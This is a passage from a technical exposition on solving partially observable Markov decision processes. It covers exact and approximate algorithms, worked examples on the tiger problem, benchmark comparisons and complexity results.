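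Linear programming, a standard method for maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints, settles both cases. To test a vector $\alpha$ against the others, the computer looks for the belief at which $\alpha$ has the greatest advantage $\delta$:

$$\text{maximise }\delta\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{s}b(s)\,\alpha(s)\ \ge\ \delta+\sum_{s}b(s)\,\alpha'(s)\ \text{ for every other }\alpha',$$

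where the $b(s)$ must be non-negative and add up to 1. If the largest $\delta$ is positive, $\alpha$ is needed at the belief found. Otherwise the computer can drop it. In the one-step tiger problem the listening plan has its greatest advantage, 44, at even odds. If listening cost 50, the largest $\delta$ would be −5. The authors of *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2025) note that a vector which another beats in every state can go at any round, since it will not contribute to later rounds either.

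The simplest exact algorithm generates all the candidates and then prunes them. It becomes impractical when there are more than a few signals. One standard test problem, about docking a space shuttle, has 8 states, 3 actions and 5 signals. After seven rounds its value function needs 481 vectors, so the algorithm would have to generate $3\times 481^5$ candidates in the next round, or about 77 trillion.

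Sondik tried to avoid this with his original "one-pass" algorithm, which works through the belief space region by region. It finds the best plan at one belief, works out the borders of the region where that plan remains best, and looks for new regions beyond those borders. Kaelbling and colleagues report that in practice it seems to run more slowly than enumeration, at least on problems with few states.

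The witness algorithm, their own method, builds a separate set of plans for each first action. It starts with the best plan at an arbitrary belief. It then alters a plan in the set by replacing the continuation after one signal with another useful plan, and uses a linear program to look for a belief at which the altered plan beats every plan in the set. Such a belief, called a witness, shows that the set is incomplete. The algorithm finds the best plan at the witness, adds it to the set, and repeats the process until no alteration produces a witness.

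Changing one continuation at a time is enough because a plan's value is its immediate reward plus a separate term for each signal. If a missing plan beats the best plan in the set at some belief, at least one of its terms must be larger than the best plan's term for the same signal, and copying that term's continuation into the best plan improves it at that belief. The running time is polynomial in the size of the problem and the number of useful plans for each first action, but that number can be very large.

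Incremental pruning, which Zhang and Liu proposed in 1996, returns to enumeration but prunes along the way. Cassandra, Littman and Zhang (2013) analysed the method and made it faster in *Incremental Pruning*, a 1997 conference paper that went online later. For a fixed first action, the backup adds one vector from each signal's list. The algorithm combines the first two lists, prunes the sums, combines the survivors with the third list, and repeats until it has used every list. This loses nothing useful, because a partial sum that is never the best cannot become the best when the same vector is added to it and its rivals. The pruned intermediate lists are also never longer than the final one. With three signals and ten vectors for each, full enumeration forms 1,000 sums. If 15 of the first 100 sums survive, incremental pruning forms only 250.

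Cassandra and colleagues compared the methods on nine small problems, with an eight-hour limit on a workstation of the time. Full enumeration finished three, all with only two signals, and was the fastest method on those. Their improved version of incremental pruning beat the witness algorithm on all nine. On a longer run of a 7-state network problem, it finished in about 43 minutes, while the witness algorithm had not finished after eight hours. It also took the shuttle problem two rounds past the point where it had 481 vectors, in about 46 minutes. Linear programs took more than 95% of the computing time in a profiled run, so later work by Zhang and Lee (2013), in *Planning with Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, and by Zilberstein (2012) aimed to speed up the pruning. The method is still in use, and *Remote Tracking with State-Dependent Sensing in Pull-Based Systems* (2025)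 applies it to the problem of when to request readings from remote sensors.

### The tiger problem without a last step

In 1994 Cassandra and colleagues used an early witness algorithm to solve the tiger problem over an infinite horizon. The optimal rule, starting from even odds, is to listen until one side leads by two sounds and then open the other door. Its value is easy to find by hand. Take $\gamma=0.95$, and let $v_0$, $v_1$ and $v_2$ be the value when the lead is zero, one and two. The beliefs in the likelier side are then 0.5, 0.85 and 0.970, so

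$$\begin{aligned}v_0&=-1+0.95\,v_1\\ v_1&=-1+0.95\,(0.745\,v_2+0.255\,v_0)\\ v_2&=6.678+0.95\,v_0.\end{aligned}$$

As before, 0.745 is the probability that the next sound agrees with a lead of one, and 6.678 is the expected reward for opening the better door at a lead of two. The solution is $v_0\approx 19.37$, $v_1\approx 21.44$ and $v_2\approx 25.08$.

The rule is optimal if no single departure from it helps. With a lead of one, opening a door is worth $-6.5+0.95\times 19.37$, or about 11.9, well below the 21.44 from listening. At even odds, opening is worth about −26.6, compared with 19.37 from listening. With a lead of two, listening once more is worth about 24.4, slightly less than the 25.08 from opening. With a lead of three or more, opening is worth at least 27.8 and listening at most 26.0. The values therefore satisfy the Bellman equation at every belief that can arise from even odds.

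A decision maker who could see the tiger would open the right door at every step and collect $10/(1-0.95)=200$. If hearing gave no information, the best policy would be to listen forever, for a total of $-1/(1-0.95)=-20$. The value of 19.37 is much closer to the second figure, and noise is only part of the reason. Even with perfect hearing, the decision maker would have to spend one step listening before opening each door, with a reward of $-1$ for that step, and would earn about 87.2. With imperfect hearing, the decision maker listens about 2.7 times per door on average and still finds the tiger behind 3% of the doors opened.

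### Finite-state controllers

Someone following this rule needs to remember only the current lead, which has five possible values. The rule can be drawn as a graph with five nodes. Each node has an action, and an arrow for each signal leads to the next node. Such a graph is a finite-state controller, and it replaces both the belief update and the search for the best vector. Each node also has its own alpha-vector, the expected total reward in each state from starting there:

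| Node | Action | Value if the tiger is on the left | Value if it is on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left leads by two | Open right | 28.40 | −81.60 |
| Left leads by one | Listen | 24.70 | 3.01 |
| No lead | Listen | 19.37 | 19.37 |
| Right leads by one | Listen | 3.01 | 24.70 |
| Right leads by two | Open left | −81.60 | 28.40 |

Evaluating any controller means solving a set of linear equations with one unknown for each pair of node and state. The tiger controller has ten unknowns, but its symmetry and the known beliefs reduced them to the three above.

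In *An Improved Policy Iteration Algorithm for Partially Observable MDPs*, Hansen turned this into a method for finding good controllers. It starts with any controller and computes its alpha-vectors. One backup then produces a new set of vectors, each with an action and a next node for every signal. If a new vector has the same action and next nodes as an existing node, that node stays as it is. If a new vector is at least as good as a node's vector in every state, the node takes on the new vector's action and next nodes. Any other new vector becomes an extra node. Nodes that have no vector in the new set can be removed, provided no remaining node leads to them. Each round gives a controller that is at least as good at every belief and better at some, unless the old one was already optimal.

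Value iteration repeats the backup without solving the equations. Hansen compared the two methods on ten problems and found the controller method faster by a factor of 10 to over 120. It takes far fewer rounds, and solving the equations takes little time compared with a backup. Some of the controllers it found had several hundred nodes. But each round still includes an exact backup, and Hansen put the limit for exact backups at the time at about ten to fifteen states, actions or signals.

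### When finitely many pieces are not enough

Over an infinite horizon the value function is still convex, because it is the limit of the convex functions $V_t$. But it may have infinitely many linear pieces, and then no finite list of vectors represents it exactly. In *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over the Infinite Horizon*, Sondik identified a class of policies, called finitely transient, for which the number of pieces is finite. A policy has boundaries in the belief space where its action changes. Roughly, as Monahan explains it, a policy is finitely transient if, after some fixed number of steps, the belief can no longer land on a boundary, whatever the initial belief and whatever signals arrive.

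One can test this by tracing the boundaries backwards. With $\gamma=0.95$, the optimal policy in the tiger problem switches from listening to opening the right-hand door at a belief of about 0.960. A sound from the left raises the belief to 0.960 from 0.810, to 0.810 from 0.430, and to 0.430 from 0.117. The next point back would be 0.023, but at that belief the decision maker opens the left-hand door, so the tracing stops. These four points and their mirror images divide the beliefs into nine intervals. All beliefs in an interval call for the same action, and each signal moves all of them into one other interval. The intervals can therefore serve as the nodes of a controller, and the value function has nine linear pieces. A decision maker who starts from even odds visits only five of the intervals.

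In other problems the tracing never ends. Sawaki and Ichikawa (1978), in *Optimal Control for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes over an Infinite Horizon*, found parts of Sondik's account unclear and gave a new definition. They proved that a policy that divides the belief space into finitely many regions with flat boundaries is finitely transient exactly when its expected cost is piecewise linear.

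When the optimal policy is not finitely transient, solving the problem over a long enough finite horizon still gives an answer arbitrarily close to the optimum. After $n$ rounds of value iteration starting from zero, the error is at most $\gamma^n R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, where $R_{\max}$ is the size of the largest reward or penalty. For the tiger problem with $\gamma=0.95$, this bound guarantees an error below 0.01 after 238 rounds. Monahan was unimpressed by such guarantees because the number of linear pieces "can very quickly exceed the storage capacity of any existing computer". Computers have far more memory now than in 1982, but the number of pieces can still grow enormously in a single round.

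Even when a finite controller is optimal, the size of the problem does not limit the size of the controller. Kaelbling and colleagues show this with the tiger problem by reducing the accuracy of listening from 0.85 to 0.65. The problem still has two states, three actions and two signals, but the decision maker must now listen until it has heard the tiger on one side five more times than on the other. This takes about 15 sounds on average instead of 2.7, and the controller needs 11 nodes instead of 5.

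Whether a lead of five is optimal depends on the discount factor, which Kaelbling and colleagues do not state for this example. A lead of five is best at 0.75, but at 0.95 a lead of six is slightly better (−13.75 against −13.84 for five). The online collection *POMDP Example Domains* lists the 1994 version of the tiger problem with a factor of 0.75 and a separate version with 0.95. The reported convergence also suggests 0.75. Kaelbling and colleagues detected no difference between successive rounds after 105 steps. At 0.95, the values would still have been changing by about 0.005 a round, compared with about $10^{-13}$ at 0.75. The 1998 article therefore almost certainly used 0.75, and its result should not be combined with the value of 19.37, which is for a factor of 0.95. For an accuracy of 0.85, a lead of two is optimal at both discount factors.

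### Free information never hurts a lone decision maker

Suppose someone with belief $b$ receives an extra signal before acting, at no cost and without any effect on the state. As in the tiger problem, the new beliefs $b^o$ average out to the old one: $\sum_o\Pr(o)\,b^o=b$. Since the value function is convex,

$$\sum_{o}\Pr(o)\,V(b^o)\ \ge\ V\Big(\sum_o\Pr(o)\,b^o\Big)=V(b).$$

The left-hand side is the expected value with the signal and the right-hand side is the value without it, so the signal cannot lower the decision maker's expected reward. This is also true because a lone decision maker can always ignore the signal and act as before. In a game, the signal may lower a player's expected reward, because other players may change their behaviour when they know that player is better informed.

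A signal has value only if it may change what the decision maker does, so even free information can be worth nothing. With one decision left and even odds, a free sound moves the tiger belief to 0.85 or 0.15, but listening is still the best action at both, so the expected reward is −1 with or without the sound. At a belief of 0.85, a second free sound raises the expected reward from −1 to 4.72, because it may bring the belief to 0.970, where opening a door is worthwhile. The first sound is therefore worth nothing by itself, but the pair is worth 5.72. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) proves that the gain from a signal is never negative for a single decision, and also bounds it from above.

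Convexity also implies that a better signal never lowers the value of the optimal policy. One signal is better than another in David Blackwell's sense if adding random noise to it produces the other. For example, hearing with an accuracy of 0.85 is better than hearing with an accuracy of 0.65, because reversing each sound at random with probability 2/7 reduces the accuracy from 0.85 to 0.65. The belief after a worse signal is then an average of the beliefs after the better signals that could have produced it, so the inequality above applies again. *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2015) uses this argument to show when a decision maker should choose the better of two sensors. Its proof uses costs, so the value function is concave and the inequality is reversed.

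These results assume that the decision maker adapts to the signal. Someone who follows a fixed bad rule can do worse with better information. A person who always opens the door the sound came from loses 61.5 on average when the signal's accuracy is 0.65 and 83.5 when it is 0.85. Monahan cites work by White and Harrington on when better signals do not reduce the value of a given, possibly suboptimal, policy.

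### When estimation and control separate

Choosing an action usually requires the whole belief, but its mean is enough when the equations are linear, the noise is Gaussian and the costs are quadratic. In this linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) case, the state is one or more real numbers, such as a vehicle's position and speed.

A one-dimensional example shows why this works. Let the state move according to $x'=x+u+w$, where $u$ is the control and $w$ is noise with mean zero and variance $W$. The decision maker wants to keep the state near zero without using much control, and so minimises the expected value of $u^2+x'^2$. If the belief about $x$ has mean $\hat x$ and variance $\Sigma$, the expected cost is

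$$u^2+(\hat x+u)^2+\Sigma+W.$$

The minimum is at $u=-\hat x/2$. Someone who knew $x$ exactly would choose $u=-x/2$, which is the same rule with the true state in place of the estimate. Uncertainty adds $\Sigma$ to the cost but does not change the best control.

Unlike the listener in the tiger problem, a decision maker in the LQG case cannot choose controls to reduce $\Sigma$ later, even when there are many steps. The decision maker knows $u$, so the control shifts the state and the estimate by the same amount and leaves the error between them unchanged. One can therefore compute the path of the error variance before the process starts.

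The general result is the separation principle. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) presents it for a finite horizon in continuous time, where the optimal control is $u(t)=-K(t)\,\hat x(t)$. The matrix $K(t)$ is the same as if the state were visible, and the Kalman filter that produces the estimate $\hat x(t)$ does not depend on the costs. Using the full-information rule with an estimate in place of the state is called certainty equivalence.

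Proving the principle took more care than the example suggests, because a controller may respond to the signals non-linearly, and the state may then no longer have a Gaussian distribution. Georgiou (2011), in *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux*, points out that some early proofs overlooked this. The paper proves the principle for all controllers whose feedback equations have a unique solution for every possible path of the signals, and extends it to some kinds of non-Gaussian noise.

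## Approximate methods for larger problems

When Hansen wrote, exact backups were practical only up to about fifteen states, and few larger problems have the linear structure that separates estimation from control. The rest require approximate methods, whose policies may not be optimal. Offline methods compute a policy in advance for every belief that may matter, while online methods plan during execution and only for the current belief.

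### Assuming the state will be revealed

QMDP, which Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling proposed in 1995, is among the least computationally demanding methods that use the whole belief. It first solves the MDP in which the state is visible. This gives a value $Q(s,a)$ for each action in each state, equal to the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state (the bracketed term in the Bellman equation for MDPs).

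At belief $b$, the decision maker takes the action $a$ with the highest average $\sum_s b(s)\,Q(s,a)$. This rule treats the current state as uncertain but every later state as known.

In the tiger problem, someone who could see the tiger would collect 10 at every step, wherever the tiger was. The future term is therefore the same for all three actions, so QMDP compares only immediate rewards. Opening the right-hand door beats listening when $110b-100>-1$, or $b>0.90$. This threshold doesn't depend on the discount factor or on how accurate listening is.

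With an accuracy of 0.85, a lead of two sounds gives a belief of 0.970, so QMDP happens to open at the same lead as the optimal rule. With an accuracy of 0.65, a lead of three gives a belief of 0.865 and a lead of four gives 0.922, so QMDP opens at four, while the optimal rule of Kaelbling and colleagues requires a lead of five. Opening too early lowers the value from −3.57 to −3.68 at a discount factor of 0.75. At a discount factor of 0.95, where a lead of six is best, it lowers the value from −13.75 to −16.56.

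QMDP listens in this problem only because listening has the smallest expected penalty at an uncertain belief. If the decision maker could also wait, without penalty and without hearing anything, QMDP would choose waiting over listening at even odds. Waiting leaves the belief unchanged, so QMDP would wait forever and earn nothing, although the optimal policy is worth at least 19.37 when the accuracy is 0.85 and $\gamma$ is 0.95. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (Ross, Pineau and colleagues, 2008) states that QMDP always rates an action that only gathers information as suboptimal.

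How far QMDP falls short of the optimum depends on the problem. *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters* (2026) includes a variant of the tiger problem in which QMDP matches the optimum of 4.586, and an active-sensing problem in which it scores 5.54 against an optimum of 7.45. The method is still used because it takes so little computation. For example, *Optimizing Task Completion Time Updates Using POMDPs* (2026) uses it to decide when to announce a new completion date for a task.

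QMDP's value estimate is also an upper bound on the true value, since free information never hurts a lone decision maker. The bound can be very loose. For the tiger problem with an accuracy of 0.85 and $\gamma=0.95$, it is $-1+0.95\times 200=189$, almost ten times the true value of 19.37.

### Backing up only at sampled beliefs

Point-based value iteration (PBVI) keeps the alpha-vectors of the exact method but computes them only at a finite set $B$ of beliefs. The backup described by Pineau, Gordon and Thrun in *Point-based approximations for fast POMDP solving* starts as the exact one does, by carrying each old vector back through each action and signal. The exact method then combines the resulting vectors in every possible way. For each belief in $B$, PBVI instead picks the vector that is best at that belief for each action and signal, adds each action's vectors to its immediate reward,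 and keeps the sum for the best action.

The new set therefore has at most one vector per belief in $B$. In the space-shuttle problem, where the exact method had about 77 trillion candidates from 481 vectors, the point-based backup starts from $3\times5\times481=7{,}215$ pieces. Each vector gives a value at every belief, so the resulting policy also covers beliefs outside $B$.

The error depends on how far any belief can be from the nearest one in $B$. Let $\delta_B$ be the largest such distance, adding up the differences in probability over all states. Suppose a backup leaves out the vector $\alpha'$ that is best at some belief $b'$, and let $\alpha$ be the vector kept for the nearest belief $b$ in $B$. Since $\alpha$ is at least as good as $\alpha'$ at $b$, the loss at $b'$ is at most

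$$(\alpha'-\alpha)\cdot(b'-b)\ \le\ \frac{R_{\max}-R_{\min}}{1-\gamma}\,\delta_B,$$

where $R_{\max}$ and $R_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest rewards. Every backup can add a loss of this size, and discounting limits their sum, so the total error over any horizon is at most

$$\frac{(R_{\max}-R_{\min})\,\delta_B}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

For the tiger problem with $\gamma=0.95$, this bound is $44{,}000\,\delta_B$, so guaranteeing an error below 1 over the whole belief space would take about 44,000 evenly spaced beliefs. But a decision maker who starts from even odds needs only five, the beliefs at leads of zero, one and two in either direction. The optimal policy never leaves these five, so repeated backups there converge to the exact value of 19.37. The bound is far too pessimistic for estimating how many beliefs a problem needs, but it does support placing them where the decision maker may end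 up.

The choice of beliefs makes a large difference to PBVI's performance in Tag, a problem with 870 states in which a robot chases a person who tends to move away. The robot sees the person only when both are in the same cell. Pineau and colleagues estimate that a single exact backup could produce more than $10^{20}$ vectors. PBVI made no progress even with more than 4,000 beliefs drawn at random from the whole space, but when it used reachable beliefs chosen to reduce the error bound, it overtook QMDP with fewer than 100 and its performance levelled off at about 250.

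### A robot looking for a patient

The same group applied PBVI to a nursing robot that has to find a patient and deliver a reminder. They took a map that a robot had recorded in a real building and divided it into two-metre squares, which gave 26 positions each for robot and patient, or 676 states. The robot could detect the patient only within two metres, and even then missed the patient 1% of the time. The reward was −1 for each move, +10 for delivering the reminder to the patient, and −100 for delivering it when the patient was absent. In the model, the patient wandered at random when the robot was far away and retreated when it came close.

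The test used an independently written robot simulator, where moves were noisier than the model assumed. The patient's behaviour was also simulated, so the map was the only real data.

| Method | Planning time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PBVI, more than 3,000 beliefs | about 11 hours | Found the patient in about 90% of trials |
| PBVI, 443 beliefs | about 1.4 hours | Found the patient in 40% of trials |
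| QMDP | 200 seconds | In the run shown, stopped at a junction and never found the patient |

With too few beliefs, the robot's plan was incomplete and led it into a corner, where it stayed. Under QMDP, the robot stopped at a junction where the probability was spread evenly over three branches, because moving in each direction had equal value. The planning times are from a 1.2 GHz Pentium II and would be much shorter now. *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs* (2011) reports that a later version of the planner found the patient in 99% of simulated trials.

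### Closing in from above and below

PBVI values are a lower bound on the optimal value if the first vector is pessimistic enough, because no later vector then exceeds the expected return of its plan. Heuristic search value iteration (HSVI), which Smith and Simmons introduced in 2004, adds an upper bound and uses the gap between the two bounds to choose which beliefs to update.

Because the value function is convex, a straight line between upper bounds at two beliefs is also an upper bound at every belief in between. Suppose a solver for the tiger problem has found the exact values at even odds, 19.37, and at certainty, 28.40, along with the vectors for those two beliefs. At a belief of 0.85, the line gives an upper bound of $0.3\times19.37+0.7\times28.40\approx25.7$, and the better of the two vectors gives a lower bound of 19.37. The true value there is 21.44. The gap of 6.3 between the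 bounds shows that a backup at 0.85 could be useful.

HSVI starts at the initial belief and repeatedly follows the action with the highest upper bound, then a signal that leads to a belief with a large remaining gap between the bounds. When it reaches a belief where the gap is small enough, it goes back along the path and updates both bounds at each belief. Choosing actions by their upper bounds is useful because either the action turns out to be good or its upper bound falls. When the bounds at the initial belief are within $\varepsilon$ of each other, the policy's value there is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum.

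*SARSOP* (Kurniawati, Hsu and Lee, 2008) narrowed the search further, to beliefs that can arise under an optimal policy. These beliefs are unknown until the problem is solved, so the algorithm guesses them and revises the guess as the bounds improve. The policy may be poor at other beliefs, as *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) points out. A decision maker whose model is wrong could easily reach one of these other beliefs.

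Good upper bounds are hard to compute because they have to hold for every policy. Solvers usually start from the fast informed bound, which assumes that the decision maker learns the state one step late. In the tiger problem this gives 87.2, the same as the value with perfect hearing, since the tiger doesn't move while someone listens. *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs* (Krale, Koops and colleagues, 2025) delays the information by two steps, which lowers the bound to 49.6, and a further refinement gives 40.5.

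These better starting bounds helped SARSOP on most of the larger benchmarks, but after an hour on each of nine problems, the upper bound still exceeded the lower one by between 6% and 135%, even with the best starting bound for each. In the Hallway2 maze, a benchmark with only 92 states, SARSOP found a policy worth 0.34 in 20 minutes, while the tightest precomputed upper bound was 0.88. A policy with a gap like this may be close to optimal, but the bounds don't rule out a much better one.

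### Searching from the current belief

Offline planning can take hours, and a small change in the model may require starting again. Ross and colleagues argue that online planning avoids much of this work because it searches only what may follow the current belief. But the decision maker must finish each search before the next action is due.

The simplest online search considers every action and signal for $d$ steps and uses an approximate value, such as QMDP's, at the end of each branch. If those values are wrong by at most $\varepsilon$, the value at the root is wrong by at most $\gamma^d\varepsilon$. With $\gamma=0.95$, searching ten steps ahead reduces this bound only from $\varepsilon$ to about $0.6\varepsilon$, and the tree has $(|A|\,|\Omega|)^{10}$ branches.

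POMCP, which Silver and Veness published in 2010, samples branches instead. It needs only a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a next state, a signal and a reward. *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (2026) describes the search as a repeated cycle:

1. Draw a state at random from a set of sampled states that represents the current belief.
2. Simulate forward through the tree. At each history $h$, choose the action that maximises $V(ha)+c\sqrt{\log N(h)/N(ha)}$, where $V(ha)$ is the average return so far from action $a$ and the $N$s count visits.
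3. On reaching a new history, add it to the tree and estimate its value by simulating a simple default policy from there.
4. Update the averages and counts along the path.

The square root is large for actions the search has rarely tried, so the search never permanently abandons any of them. When time runs out, the decision maker takes the action with the highest average, receives a real signal and continues from the part of the tree that matches this action and signal. If the sampled states represent the belief correctly, the averages converge to the optimal values as the number of simulations grows.

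The sampled states are called particles, and we update the belief by counting them instead of applying Bayes' rule. In the tiger problem, we might start with 1,000 particles, 500 with the tiger on each side, and simulate listening for each. If the real sound comes from the left, we keep only the particles whose simulated sound also came from the left. About 425 of the 500 left-hand particles survive, along with 75 of the right-hand ones, so the new belief that the tiger is on the left is about $425/500=0.85$, which matches Bayes' rule. The computation for each update depends on the number of particles rather than the number of states.

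This kind of particle filter fails when the signal actually received is rare. If its probability is 1 in 5,000, most sets of 1,000 particles will not produce it, which leaves no particles to represent the belief. A weighted filter keeps every particle, weights it by the probability $O(s',a,o)$ of the received signal, and draws a new set in proportion to the weights. It still needs some particles near the true state. Signals that are real numbers cause another problem, because no two simulations give the same one and the search tree never grows past its first step. *Finite-Time Analysis of MCTS in Continuous POMDP Planning* (2026) describes the usual remedy, progressive widening, which adds new branches gradually as the number of visits grows.

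Convergence in the limit does not guarantee that a search will perform well with a fixed budget. In the active-sensing problem where QMDP scored 5.54, POMCP scored 5.52 with 3,072 simulated steps per decision. A search over a sparse tree of particle beliefs scored 7.18 with 2,688 steps, close to the optimum of 7.45. *Scalable Rao-Blackwellized Online Planning for High-Dimensional POMDPs* (2026) adds that simulated returns vary so much in high-dimensional problems that reliable averages require far more simulations.

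DESPOT (Somani and colleagues, 2013) fixes the random events in advance by drawing a number of scenarios. Each scenario consists of a starting state and a list of random numbers that determines every later move and signal. The tree then includes every action but only the signals that occur in some scenario. With five actions and 30 signals, a full tree has about 506 million branches after four steps. With 500 scenarios, DESPOT's tree has at most $500\times5^4=312{,}500$ branches at that depth. The search keeps upper and lower bounds on the value of each node and concentrates on the most promising nodes, much as HSVI does. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (2026) notes that, given enough time, DESPOT returns an optimal action with high probability. With too few scenarios, a plan may look good only because it fits the random numbers drawn, so one version of DESPOT penalises large plans.

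Later planners run many more simulations. VOPP, the planner in *Vectorized Online POMDP Planning* (2025), stores the whole tree as arrays on a graphics processor and, according to *VOiLA* (2026), runs tens of thousands of simulations in parallel. The average rewards below are for two benchmarks at different planning times per step. In MARS(20,20), a single planner controls multiple robots that collect rocks. HyP-DESPOT is an earlier parallel version of DESPOT.

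| Planner | Navigation, 0.01 s | Navigation, 1 s | MARS(20,20), 0.01 s | MARS(20,20), 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOPP | 8.8 | 11.9 | 31.1 | 58.8 |
| HyP-DESPOT | 3.1 | 9.3 | 14.3 | 47.9 |
| DESPOT | 0.3 | 8.7 | 10.4 | 20.9 |
| POMCP | −2.1 | −0.5 | −588.3 | 6.7 |

On MARS, VOPP did better in 0.01 seconds than DESPOT did in one second. Some of this advantage comes from the hardware. On a larger version of MARS with 3,025 actions, VOPP averaged 45.1 with one second per step, and the other three crashed.

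### Searching over small controllers

One can also fix the number of nodes in a finite-state controller and search for the best controller of that size, instead of approximating the value function. Evaluating a controller only requires solving linear equations, but there are $(|A|\,n^{|\Omega|})^n$ deterministic controllers with $n$ nodes. The tiger problem has about 2.4 billion with five nodes and about $10^{28}$ with eleven. Practical methods therefore start with some controller and improve it step by step.

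Methods that search for a good controller can get stuck, as Spaan warns. In the tiger problem with a listening accuracy of 0.65 and $\gamma=0.95$, a controller that always listens needs one node and is worth −20. Controllers that wait for one side to lead by one, two or three observations before opening a door are worth about −288, −75 and −28. Waiting for a lead of four is worth −16.56, which is better than always listening, but it takes nine nodes. A search that adds a little memory at a time and accepts only improvements could therefore stop at the controller that always listens.

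The Tag results in *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs* show what a small controller can and cannot do. The rewards can be compared, but the times were measured on different machines from the early 2000s. Perseus is a point-based method that updates randomly selected beliefs in each round.

| Method | Average reward | Planning time (s) | Size of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSVI | −6.37 | 10,113 | 1,657 vectors |
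| PBVI | −6.75 | 8,946 | 203 vectors |
| Perseus | −6.85 | 3,076 | 205 vectors |
| Local search over controllers | −8.31 | 100,054 | 30 nodes |
| Bounded policy iteration over controllers | −9.18 | 59,772 | 940 nodes |
| QMDP | −16.62 | 1.33 | 5 vectors |

The 30-node controller took the longest to find and performed worse than the point-based policies, but it is very easy to execute and check. Recent work combines controllers with other methods. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* queries DESPOT for actions after selected sequences of signals, learns a controller from the answers and verifies it with a model checker. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds controllers from policies that a neural network learned by trial and error.

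### How large a problem offline solvers can handle

RockSample is the usual test of how well a method scales. A robot moves on an $n\times n$ grid with $k$ rocks, each good or bad, and collects good ones before leaving. It knows its own position and can check a rock with a sensor that gets less reliable with distance. There are $n^2\,2^k$ states, so each extra rock doubles the number.

*Neural Value Iteration* (You, Çakır and colleagues, 2025) compared four offline planners on the same problem. Two of them build controllers by simulation. MCVI (Monte Carlo value iteration) adds nodes through backups at sampled beliefs, while POMCGS, from *Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Graph Search* (2025), grows a search tree and merges nodes with similar beliefs. Another, the paper's own neural value iteration (NVI), replaces each alpha-vector with a small neural network that estimates the value of a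 plan from any given state.

| Grid and rocks | States | Time limit | SARSOP | POMCGS | MCVI | NVI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7, 8 rocks | 12,544 | 1 hour | 21.57 | 20.17 | 17.34 | 18.95 |
| 11×11, 11 rocks | 247,808 | 6 hours | 19.09 | 18.53 | 13.78 | 17.51 |
| 15×15, 15 rocks | 7,372,800 | 24 hours | – | 13.45 | 10.78 | 13.60 |
| 20×20, 20 rocks | 419,430,400 | 24 hours | – | 3.91 (out of memory) | 4.57 | 12.31 |

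SARSOP had the highest average reward wherever it could run. But the time limits exclude loading, and for the 11×11 problem SARSOP needed about 14 GB of memory and more than a day to load and initialise the model. In the largest problem, a single alpha-vector would contain 419 million numbers, whereas one of the networks takes up less than 20 MB. However, a network's fitted value may be higher than the plan can achieve, so the result is no longer a guaranteed lower bound.

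You et al. also used reinforcement learning to train a neural network with memory, without a planner. It averaged 7.73 on the smallest problem, and training often settled on a policy that sent the robot straight to the exit. They mention that another group got better results on RockSample with this approach, perhaps because of different settings.

*Feature-Based Belief Aggregation for Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems* (2025) groups beliefs by shared features and plans over the groups. HSVI and SARSOP did as well or better on small RockSample problems. But on CAGE-2, a benchmark about defending a computer network, this method was the only value-based method tested that could run.

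## How hard the problem is for one agent

Faster computers and better solvers keep making more POMDPs solvable, but complexity theory shows that this has limits. Its results concern the worst case, meaning the hardest problems that count as POMDPs, and they depend heavily on the horizon, discounting and whether an approximate answer is good enough.

### The vocabulary of hardness

Complexity theorists classify yes-or-no problems, so they rephrase planning as the question of whether some policy has an expected total reward above a given number. Four terms are enough for most of the results:

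- P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input.
- NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed proof of a "yes" in polynomial time.
- PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
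- A problem is undecidable if no algorithm gives the right answer in every case, even with unlimited time and memory.

A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class translates easily into it, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Everything in P is in NP, and everything in NP is in PSPACE. Nobody has proved that the three classes differ, but most complexity theorists believe they do. If so, a PSPACE-complete problem has no polynomial-time algorithm.

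### Finite horizons

In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987), Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that planning in an MDP is P-complete. With $K$ states, $K$ actions and $K$ steps, working backwards takes about $K^4$ operations, because each step involves comparing $K$ actions in each of $K$ states, and evaluating each action means averaging over $K$ next states. Because the problem is P-complete, using many processors in parallel probably wouldn't speed it up much. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also proved that planning in a POMDP is PSPACE-complete when the horizon is at most the number of states.

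The condition on the horizon prevents the process from being exponentially longer than the input, since a horizon of a million steps takes only seven digits to write. Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives*, know of no result that settles the complexity without this condition.

The problem is in PSPACE because a computer can go through the histories one at a time. It follows one branch of actions and signals to the end, adds the result to a running total, erases the branch and starts on the next. The running time is exponential, but the computer never stores more than one branch and a few totals for each step.

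Turning a logical formula into a POMDP shows why the problem is PSPACE-hard. Take the formula "($x$ or $y$) and (not $x$ or not $y$)". At the start, one of the two clauses is picked at random, and the decision maker never learns which. The decision maker chooses whether $x$ is true, and a fair coin, which the decision maker sees, determines whether $y$ is true. The reward is 1 if the hidden clause is true and 0 otherwise. Since either clause may be the hidden one, the decision maker can be sure of the reward only if both are true.

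If the coin sets $y$ first, the decision maker can always give $x$ the opposite value and earn 1. If the decision maker goes first, the coin makes both clauses true only half the time, and the expected reward is at most 3/4. The POMDP is therefore worth 1 in the first case, where it is true that for every $y$ some $x$ satisfies the formula, and less than 1 in the second, where it is false that a single $x$ satisfies the formula for every $y$. Deciding whether long statements of this kind are true is the standard PSPACE-complete problem. The POMDP stays small because its state records only the hidden clause, the next variable and whether the clause is true yet.

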